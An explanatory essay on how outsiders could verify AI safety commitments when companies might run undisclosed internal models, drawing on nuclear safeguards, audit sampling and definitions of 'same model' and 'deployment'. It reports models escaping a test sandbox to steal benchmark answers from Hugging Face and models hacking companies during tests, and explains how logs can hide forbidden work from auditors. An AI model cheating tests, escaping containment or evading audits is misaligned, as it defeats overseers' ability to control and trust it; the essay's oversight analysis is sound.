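# Verifying AI Safety Commitments When a Company Could Run Undisclosed Models

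## What AI companies have promised, and what would need checking

Verifying AI safety commitments means checking, from outside a company, whether it does what it said it would do with its AI models. The largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have said that they will monitor their models for dangerous abilities and let outsiders assess their safeguards. Some now also talk of slowing down. Outsiders can test a model that a company hands over, but it is much harder for them to find out whether the company is running another model that it did not hand over.

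A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers. The developer trains a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Pretraining is the long first stage of this process. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, and a company that keeps a checkpoint can run it like any other model. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. Training and inference both use compute, or computing power, which in practice means specialised chips and the hours they run. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public has access.

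Internal deployment matters because the companies now use their models to build the next ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic. It found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post hostile to Anthropic, is the source for these figures and also says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

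### Model A and model B

Suppose an auditor spends a month testing model A, finds nothing alarming and passes it. During the same month, the company's researchers work with a stronger model, B, that nobody has mentioned to the auditor. The report on A may be completely accurate, but anyone who reads it as a report on what the company is running will be wrong, and further testing of A will not correct the mistake.

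Models like B exist. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed-off test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was more capable and unreleased, and OpenAI called it "an internal-only research prototype" in a statement quoted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the prototype's part itself, and nothing in Nolan's account suggests that the company had hidden the prototype from an auditor with a right to see it. But OpenAI never meant to release the prototype, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have covered it.

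### Five kinds of promise

Undisclosed models make some commitments much harder to verify than others. Pre-release testing is among the easier ones, at least for the test itself. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, while a voluntary standard adopted by several evaluators puts the time often needed at 20 or more. This was poor access, but SecureBio knew how many days it had received and could publish the number.

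Outsiders can also partly check the safeguards on a public product. Anthropic has held some newer models back from general release until its misuse classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous uses) improve, and once such a model is released, anyone can test it for gaps. But these tests don't show whether the same safeguards cover the copy that staff use.

A promise to report incidents is harder to check, because from outside an unreported incident looks the same as no incident. Anthropic has committed to admitting outside evaluators whose duties include reporting incidents. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes a federal law that would give developers 15 days to report serious security incidents to an agency, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But a company can only report incidents it knows about. Hugging Face had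 detected the July intrusion and contacted law enforcement before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing.

To verify limits on internal use, a checker has to know about model B from the start. Anthropic says that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment (making models do what their developers intend), security and safety is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not say that anyone checks compliance with the 14-day limit or logs which jobs use the new model. The objection seems right. To confirm compliance, an outsider would need the date training ended, a record of what every research team ran over the next 14 days, and some reason to think the record was complete.

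Limits on the pace of development raise the same problem over a longer period. Anthropic says it planned to begin pretraining its next model in November and has postponed it until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Nobody outside the company saw the original date. The one piece of better evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, before its stock-market listing, which already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even a hostile Tech Trenches post accepts that something was delayed. But this doesn't establish whether another training run went ahead in the meantime.

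### How verification became a live question in 2026

Fifteen American AI companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023, and Apple joined them the next year, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). In 2026, people at these companies began to talk seriously about slowing down, and a company that slows down wants to know whether its rivals have too.

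On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Experts told Nolan that no single company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk falling behind less cautious rivals, and that the labs therefore want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify that a slowdown is happening.

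Although many people signed, their agreement was limited. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects some of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to responding to a crisis in a panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

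In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors and because the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic with more capable models. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access close to that of an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, some of which would need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators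 without waiting for anyone else.

Amodei calls the evaluators "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments", and his argument for them comes close to the problem of model B. Anthropic's published reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but he concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that people inside the company could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether it follows the practices it claims to.

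What would need checking depends on how pacing is defined. Amodei uses it to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm this. He does not mean halting training. Evaluators can at least begin this work with the models a company has disclosed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more strictly, as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level come into existence within a jurisdiction. Under that definition, one hidden model above that level is enough to break the agreement.

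The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The document is one page long and sets out four layers of oversight:

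1. The company runs controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks this as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they turn up.

The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and its text leaves room for later legislation. It establishes no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company's external auditor is to assess whether its controls work as intended. None of the four layers, as the two newspapers describe them, includes giving that auditor a list of the company's models.

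Amodei went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law built on five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* gives the gist of them, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an attack on the whole plan, gives the details:

1. *Risk assessment.* A company assesses the risks of a new frontier model before training it or deploying it internally, as well as before release.
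2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or third parties they license, test for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. The government may block release, and also training and internal use.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company must admit them. They come from the government or from private organisations that it licenses.
4. *A speed limit.* For a waiting period, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Safety and security work would probably get narrow exceptions.
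5. *Pacing.* A qualified agency sets capability thresholds with matching safety and security requirements, and blocks models that cross a threshold without meeting them.

Four of the five directly concern what a company does before a release or without one, and the evaluators in the third would be there to observe it. This goes far beyond release testing and is correspondingly harder to check. Amodei also prefers blocking models to capping compute. An inspector could in principle check a compute cap by counting chips and hours, without examining any models. A capability threshold only works on models that are submitted for testing, so a regulator who relies on thresholds needs another way to find undisclosed models.

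Critics doubted both the plan and its sponsor. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, and that case-by-case approval might therefore let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI liked much of the essay but pointed out that the one federal bill Anthropic had promoted did little of what Amodei was now recommending.

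### Who checks, and how much they can see

When a company makes a promise on its own, it also chooses who checks it and sets the terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Access may still be generous, and an embedded evaluator could see more than a regulator who only reads reports. But the company can narrow that access or change the promise. Amodei himself writes, in a line that thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". If companies make an agreement with each other, their rivals will also want proof, but no company will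 willingly give rivals access to its trade secrets.

Under domestic law, a public authority or someone it licenses can do the checking, and a company cannot simply decline. Amodei's model is banking, where government examiners work inside the large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in bank supervision and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, explained how his evaluators would differ from bank examiners in a CNBC report relayed by 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Bank examiners have access to internal systems and staff, and supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business or, in the extreme, close the bank. The evaluators in Amodei's September plan could only investigate and report, though his November principles would add the power to block. Hill also conceded that bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses despite their powers. For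 now the comparison is mostly hypothetical, since no law required third-party evaluation of frontier models when NPR surveyed the field around the signing of the Accord.

Between states, the checker is a foreign government or a body that both sides accept, and it starts with the least access of any checker. An American regulator looking for model B can expect help from American courts, but a foreign inspector may find that the host government knows about model B, wants it, and is helping to hide it. Some experts told Nolan that the way forward would be a deal like those for nuclear arms control, with verification and mutual constraint. By November 2026, the United States and China had only taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would not let either government see the other's models or computers.

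## What verification has to establish

Rival companies, regulators and foreign inspectors would have different levels of access, but all of them would want to know whether anyone had broken the rule. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) defines verification as the ability to detect non-compliance. Detection should ideally be reliable and early, meaning that a violation would very probably come to light, and would do so before the violator gained any meaningful advantage. The paper is about agreements between states, but a regulator who discovers a company's hidden model a year late has the same problem.

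Evaluation, unlike verification, measures what a particular model can do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that an inspector could have a perfect set of evaluations and still not know about hidden models that should be evaluated. Verification and evaluation overlap in one task, confirming that reported test results are genuine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this as one of three goals for inspectors, along with locating AI computers and confirming that known computers are not running a large training job.

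Transparency concerns what a company says about itself. A list of models or a safety report gives an auditor something to check, but until someone checks it, readers have to rely on the company's word.

Enforcement is the response to a breach. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, keeps enforcement separate from verification. According to Baker and colleagues, the agency reports apparent violations, mainly to the UN Security Council, and states decide how to respond. Some tools would combine the two. For example, chips that cannot run unapproved work would verify a rule and enforce it at the same time.

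Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that, besides detecting violations, verification deters parties who expect to be caught and lets honest parties show that they comply. Pacing agreements depend heavily on honest companies being able to show compliance.

Verifying that a company followed a rule doesn't show that the rule is a good one. Inspectors might confirm that a company trained a model with fewer operations than a set limit, but as Baker and colleagues note, someone would still have to work out whether that limit reduces the danger.

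### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is a statement by a company or state of which models and computers it has and how it uses them. It is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. Suppose a company declares that it runs model A on 20,000 chips, and an auditor confirms every detail. If the company also runs model B, the declaration is correct but incomplete.

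The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are using nuclear material for weapons. The IAEA describes safeguards as measures for independently verifying that what states declare is both correct and complete. In practice, its inspectors concentrated on correctness for about two decades, visiting declared facilities and measuring declared material.

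This approach missed an undeclared enrichment programme in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's reactor fuel, including highly enriched uranium, was under safeguards, but the enrichment programme was running elsewhere in the country. According to an article in the IAEA's own bulletin, the press had speculated about clandestine work for years, but no hard information was available.

After the war, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. Iraq removed equipment and material from sites even after the chief inspector had ordered that nothing be moved, and the inspectors' photographs strengthened their suspicion that these items came from undeclared enrichment work. According to a 1991 IAEA report, the team concluded by the end of its second inspection that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium by electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses magnetic fields to separate heavier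 uranium atoms from lighter ones. More careful measurement of the declared fuel would not have revealed the secret enrichment.

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to improve its checks on completeness. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a template for an agreement that a state signs in addition to its existing safeguards agreement. Under it, the state gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA maintains in its safeguards glossary that it already had the right and duty to cover all of a state's nuclear material. The protocol gave inspectors better means of doing so.

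The agency now words its conclusions to reflect what it could check. Hiroshima for Peace reports that in one annual round in the early 2020s, the agency concluded for 72 countries that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 45 countries without an Additional Protocol, it concluded only that *declared* material did. It reached the same limited conclusion for another 60 countries, where it was still assessing whether anything undeclared existed.

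AI auditors could copy this practice. Finding that the models they were shown passed is different from looking for other models and finding no sign of any. An auditor under the White House Accord who receives no list of models could report only the first finding.

Even the broader finding falls short of proof. The IAEA says it cannot provide absolute assurance and aims for credible assurance instead. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show it has an AI capability by using it, and can give a convincing account of what one team does, but will struggle to show that no other team exists.

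Checking whether a declaration is correct sometimes reveals that it is incomplete. In the early 1990s, inspectors in North Korea found results that did not fit the country's first declaration. They asked to visit two undeclared sites and take samples of waste, but North Korea refused. The IAEA's board still reported the country to the Security Council, because the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. An AI agreement could likewise treat a refusal to open a data centre as a breach in itself.

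The comparison with AI fails in several ways, one of which is that nuclear inspectors can detect missing material by weighing what remains. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kilograms, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. If 8 kilograms disappear from a store, the remaining stock no longer matches the records. A model checkpoint is a file, which an employee can copy without removing the original, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

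Baker and colleagues would keep accounts of computing power rather than stored data or algorithms, partly because chips take up far more space. But chip-hours measure how much computing a company did and reveal little about which model it was running.

The 8-kilogram figure also stays roughly constant, while the computing needed to reach a given capability falls as algorithms improve. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that a training run could stay below an agreed limit and still produce what the limit was meant to prevent.

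IAEA inspectors also have legal authority, which comes from agreements that states have signed and, in Iraq, came from the country's military defeat. A company's voluntary promise does not give anyone a legal right to search its buildings.

### What a random sample can find

An auditor cannot examine everything that runs on a large group of computers, so in practice the auditor would check a sample. Suppose the company keeps a log of every job, meaning every separate piece of work that its machines perform, and a share *f* of the logged jobs breaks the rule. If the auditor picks one job at random, the chance that it is clean is 1 − *f*. The chance that *s* independent picks are all clean is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *s* times. The auditor therefore finds at least one violation with probability

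P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*

If one job in 1,000 breaks the rule (*f* = 0.1%) and the auditor makes 3,000 checks, the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, because the chance of finding none is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%.

The number of checks an auditor needs depends on how rare violations are. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor needs roughly 3/*f* checks, where *f* is the fraction of jobs that break the rule. That means 300 checks if one job in 100 breaks the rule and 30,000 if one in 10,000 does. The size of the log makes little difference as long as it is much larger than the sample, so at the same violation rate, 3,000 checks work about as well on ten million jobs as on one million. If only one job in ten million is forbidden, 3,000 checks have about a 0.03% chance of finding it.

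The formula assumes that the auditor chooses the jobs at random, that the company cannot edit the log once it knows which jobs were chosen, and that the auditor always recognises a violation. If the auditor recognises only half of the violations it examines, the 95% chance of detection falls to about 78%.

Now suppose the company leaves the forbidden jobs out of the log. The auditor can only pick from the logged jobs, and the share of those that break the rule is zero. The formula gives 1 − (1 − 0)^*s*, which is zero however large *s* is, so the auditor would find nothing even after checking every entry.

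A company that wants to cheat and knows about the audit will prefer to leave a violation out of its logs rather than falsify an entry. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification scheme is generally about as likely to detect a violation as its weakest part, because a rational cheater chooses the route least likely to be detected. If one part has a 95% chance of finding logged violations but no part can find unlogged ones, the overall chance of catching such a company is close to zero.

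Sampling the log can still catch carelessness, or a team that breaks the rule without management's knowledge and cannot alter the records. It is useful against a determined company only if the log is also compared with something the company does not control, such as an independent measure of how much its chips have been used. The arithmetic is the same whether the commitment is a private agreement, a domestic law or a treaty.

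### Four cases

Suppose a company has had model A tested and has declared where and how it uses A. It could depart from that declaration in four ways.

| Case | What is wrong with the declaration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A different model behind a public service | Incorrect: users are not getting the model that the company named | The company serves model B under A's name |
| The tested model in an altered configuration | Incorrect: the weights match, but the set-up does not | Staff use A without the misuse filters that the evaluators saw |
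| An undeclared model on declared computers | Incomplete: the auditor knows the data centre but not everything that runs there | Researchers run B on the same chips as A |
| An undeclared model on undeclared computers | Incomplete: both the model and the machines are missing | The company runs B in a data centre that the auditor has never heard of |

The table follows Baker and colleagues' division, which adapts the IAEA's framework to AI. They distinguish between two tasks. The first is to check that declarations about the use of computing power are accurate and that the declared uses comply with the rules. The second is to check that there are no undeclared uses. They then divide undeclared uses by whether the computers are known.

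A company could run an undeclared model on declared or undeclared computers, and both cases have close nuclear parallels. Using declared computers is like the IAEA's example of an operator who puts undeclared uranium into a declared reactor, lets it turn partly into plutonium and takes it out again, because both hide an activity inside a known facility. Using undeclared computers corresponds to Iraq's secret enrichment programme.

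Different commitments can be broken in different ways. A company can break a promise about pre-release testing by substituting another model after the test or changing the configuration. Anthropic's promise not to use a new model for capability research for 14 days is most vulnerable to undeclared use on declared computers. If OpenAI had owed an auditor a full list of its models and had left off the research prototype that took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, the prototype would have been an undeclared model on declared computers.

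Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and they warn that smaller deployments could disappear within the margin of error of physical measurements such as power use. A company could also combine different kinds of violation, each below the threshold, for instance by running part of a forbidden project on declared machines and the rest on hidden ones. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each part at half the overall limit.

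### False alarms

An auditor will sometimes see signs of a violation where there is none. A recomputation check on an honest log can produce a mismatch, because chips round numbers as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. Baker and colleagues think that engineers can remove the known causes of this problem, but they accept that small violations may be hard to tell from noise with methods based on sampling and approximation.

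The sampling formula shows how quickly false alarms become a problem. Suppose one honest job in 1,000 fails its check by accident. In 3,000 checks at a company that has done nothing wrong, the auditor would see an average of three false alarms and have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

To avoid accusing honest companies, the auditor might act only on seven or more alarms. It would then accuse an honest company about 3% of the time. But a company that broke the rule in one job in 1,000 would produce about six alarms on average, three real and three accidental, and the auditor would act against it only about 39% of the time. With 30,000 checks, the honest company would average 30 alarms and the rule-breaking one 60, and the auditor could nearly always tell them apart. More checks cost more money, though, and expose more of the company's work.

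The auditor can also look more closely at whatever raised the alarm. Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly burdensome responses to an ambiguous finding. The auditor could first ask for clarification, then conduct a focused investigation, then demand more intrusive checks in a narrow area. After that, the auditor could impose partial penalties or demand that the company temporarily shut down some computers.

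A domestic regulator can take the early steps fairly easily. Between rival states, even a request for clarification may look like an accusation, so it would help for the parties to agree on the steps in advance.

### Late detection

The IAEA plans its inspections around how quickly a state could turn diverted material into parts for a bomb. Its glossary puts this at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium enriched to less than 20%. Annual inspections would be too late for all but the slowest of these routes.

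Training a frontier model usually takes months, so inspectors have some time to notice an unauthorised run. Daley argues that if they discover it only after the company has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. He therefore wants records that inspectors can check during training and a quick procedure for challenging a suspicious run.

Once a model exists, an auditor has much less time to catch a breach. A company that already has model B can have its researchers using it the same day. An auditor who visited twice a year would usually discover a breach of Anthropic's 14-day limit only after the two weeks were over and the researchers had already benefited. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would give an auditor longer, but visits six months apart could still miss the whole period.

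Late discovery could still deter a company if the penalty outweighed the head start. But nobody can take back what the researchers learned from the model before it was discovered.

### Inspection and secrecy

More frequent and more detailed inspection would reduce all of these problems, but it would also reveal more. Daley takes up Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is so rare because the access a state needs to judge whether its adversary is complying may also reveal the adversary's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a war. Harack and colleagues give Iraq as an example. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime.

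A data centre poses the same difficulty, because permitted and forbidden work can run on the same chips. According to Daley, an inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a limit might ask for chip inventories, details of how the chips connect, network traffic and information about the training itself. The inspector could also learn from these how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how a leading lab organises its most valuable process.

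Baker and colleagues consider a list of who owns which computers less sensitive than a record of what the computers are doing, which would contain a company's weights and algorithms. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though this could help the other side choose targets. Governments and companies might therefore agree fairly readily to declare lists of data centres. But an undeclared model on declared computers would show up only in the more sensitive records.

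Baker and colleagues propose secure machines that would take in detailed information and release little more than a verdict on compliance. This would help, though Daley doubts it would remove the conflict. Someone who collected a long series of verdicts and compared them with satellite images, power use and hiring could still work out a lab's schedule. Better AI would make it easier both to detect cheating and to draw such inferences. A country that feared this would hand over less data, and its adversary would then have more doubts and ask for more access.

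Negotiators have faced this conflict before, and in one case they dropped part of the rule. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites in person, and each visit would also be an opportunity to spy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had proposed three visits a year, while the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

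Opponents of a complete ban also pointed to cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side could emphasise the assumptions that suited it.

The talks on a complete ban failed. Inspections were a major obstacle, and the two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty the governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive inspection.

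How much doubt governments will tolerate depends on what they think a hidden violation could do to them. According to Harack and colleagues, states accepted a ban on biological weapons without a verification protocol partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten them. For chemical weapons, states did not agree to a convention until they had solved verification, which took decades. Harack and colleagues expect that governments may also demand a high degree of certainty about AI because of its potential strategic value.

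Negotiators of an AI agreement could leave out internal deployment because it is hard to verify, as nuclear test-ban negotiators once left out underground tests. Outsiders can query a public model, and they may notice a very large training run from the chips and electricity it needs. To check which models a company's own staff are using, they have to enter the company or rely on its internal records. An agreement that covered only public releases and large training runs would be easier to negotiate, but a company could comply with it fully while its researchers used an undisclosed model trained before the agreement began.

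## What counts as the same model and as a deployment, in practice and in law

An agreement could also leave out internal use by accident, through loose definitions. Suppose a company promises to test every model before deployment. It tests a checkpoint in June, trains it for another month and gives the result to forty researchers, who use it every day, but never releases it to customers. The company has broken its promise only if the July checkpoint counts as a different model from the June one and the researchers' use counts as deployment. At present, the company usually decides both.

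### Four tests of "same model"

Under the strictest test, two copies are the same model only if every number in their weights matches. An auditor with access to both files can check this by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes.

A looser test compares outputs. Models usually generate text partly at random, so one model can answer the same question in different ways, and the auditor has to compare probabilities rather than single answers. Under this test, models A and B are the same if *P*_A(*y* | *x*) = *P*_B(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x* and answer *y*, where *P*_A(*y* | *x*) is the probability that A gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. Nobody can try every prompt, so the auditor learns only that the two models are hard to tell apart on the prompts tried.

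Two models might also count as the same if they have the same capabilities, which in practice means similar scores on a set of tests. Alternatively, the comparison could cover the whole system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines an AI system as the weights and architecture plus components such as prompts and the databases a model can search, because these strongly affect what the model can do. Tools and safeguards belong in the definition for the same reason.

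These tests give conflicting results for most of the cases an auditor would encounter. The last row covers two Anthropic models that reports describe as one model with different safeguards.

| Case | Same weights? | Same outputs? | Same capabilities? | Same whole system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later checkpoint | No | No | Unknown until someone tests it | No |
| A fine-tuned copy (one with extra training for a particular purpose) | No | Not on the tasks it trained for | Often similar on other tasks | No |
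| A compressed copy | No | Nearly | Usually a little weaker | No |
| A version without refusals | No | Only on harmless requests | Roughly | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Yes, if the reports are right | Yes, until the safeguards step in | Yes, though some users cannot reach all of them | No |

If two models count as the same only when their weights are identical, every checkpoint is a new model and needs its own tests. SecureBio spent four days testing GPT-6 Astra on biology alone, so nobody could do the same for every checkpoint that a training run saves. If two models count as the same when their capabilities match, the June tests still apply in July only if a month of training added no important capabilities. The company can't know that without running the tests again.

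A company can round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on fewer chips. This changes nearly every number in the file but usually has little effect on what the model does. The company can also train a smaller model to imitate the larger one, which is called distillation. The smaller model shares no weights with the original but may have much of its ability.

Companies can also make versions of a model that do not refuse dangerous requests, so that testers can see what the model would do if its safeguards failed. Such a version answers ordinary questions much as the public one does, so an auditor who compared them only on those questions could easily take them for the same model. A capability test would not distinguish them either, because both versions have the same knowledge in their weights. For anyone worried about misuse, they should count as different models, because only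 the public version refuses dangerous requests.

Comparing weights would mislead the auditor in a different way with Fable and Mythos. If the reports are right, the two models have the same weights, so measurements of raw ability on one hold for the other. But evidence that Fable's safeguards block a dangerous request would not be evidence that Mythos blocks it too.

Companies have run models internally without their public safeguards. Gioino (2026) reports in *We can't trust them completely* that Anthropic said its models lacked the monitoring and classifiers of the public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. OpenAI said it had intentionally not enabled its safeguards in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, concluded from such incidents that published evaluations may not have represented where companies actually used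 the models. The incidents are weak evidence about what ordinary staff use from day to day, because they happened during tests and a tester may have good reason to switch safeguards off.

European regulators use descent, a test that is not in the table. According to PPC Land, the European Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run and including everything the same provider does to it afterwards. The July checkpoint, the rounded copy and the version without refusals would all be the same model as the June checkpoint. This stops a company from escaping a duty by renaming a model, but it also lets a company truthfully say it tested "the model" when it tested only an early checkpoint. The guidelines reduce this problem somewhat by requiring the provider to keep its documentation up to date.

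The American state laws give companies more discretion. California's SB 53 requires a public report when a company deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the company explains in its published safety framework how it decides which changes are substantial. The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate (2026), has the same rule, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

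All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they count later fine-tuning towards the total, so a company can't stay under the limit by splitting the training into stages. It may be able to stay under the limit through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. If the small model is trained from scratch with fewer operations than the limit, the laws don't clearly count the operations used to train the large model.

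Different duties need different tests of whether two models count as the same. Descent works best for a list of models, because one entry can cover a whole family and renaming a model does not take it off the list. To check that a company is running the exact model it handed over, an auditor needs to compare weights. A claim that a model is safe to use should apply only to the whole system that the evaluators saw.

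### When use becomes deployment

In ordinary speech, deploying a model means releasing it. The three state laws define it similarly. Under them, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets someone outside the company use the model, change it, copy it or combine it with other programs. Stix and colleagues count a system as internally deployed once it is available "exclusively for the developing organization". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that internal deployment can be temporary or last for the model's whole life, and that its uses can range from helping with legal paperwork to running large parts of a company's research.

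On a literal reading of Stix and colleagues' definition, a researcher who loads a new checkpoint for an afternoon to see whether it works has probably deployed it internally. Counting this as deployment would be impractical, since people have to run a model to test it. But a "trial" can last for months and involve hundreds of people, so an exemption for trials needs a limit on both.

Using a model across a company as a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software with little supervision) could speed up the company's research more than any public release. But no third party has access, so the company has not deployed the model under any of the three state laws. The laws still require the company's framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", though none of them defines "extensively".

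During training, a model may practise with live tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Most definitions of deployment would exclude this, because nobody is using the model for work yet. But if the tools connect to the internet, the model can already affect people outside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A rule meant to prevent accidents would therefore have to apply before deployment, even if deployment is defined broadly.

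Business partners are third parties, so giving them a model normally counts as deploying it. The state laws make an exception if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and Illinois also makes one for research. Without such an exception, giving a model to SecureBio for testing would be a deployment. But a partner might use the model in its daily business and send back feedback on how well it works. Whether the main purpose is then evaluation could depend on how the company words the contract.

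Or suppose a company puts a model on a public website under a code name to see how people rate it. These raters are third parties too, and on the natural reading the company has to publish its safety report by the time they get access. The company could argue that the main purpose is evaluation. If that argument succeeded, thousands of people could be using a model with no published safety report, without knowing whose model it was.

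### Unannounced, undisclosed and concealed

A model is unannounced if the public has not heard of it. This is normal before a release. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. A model is undisclosed to an auditor if the auditor was entitled to know about it and the company did not mention it. That can happen through carelessness, or because the company thinks a July checkpoint is the same model as the June one. Concealment requires intent, so an auditor who finds a model missing from a list has found a failure to disclose, but would need further evidence, such as altered logs or instructions to staff, to show that the company hid it.

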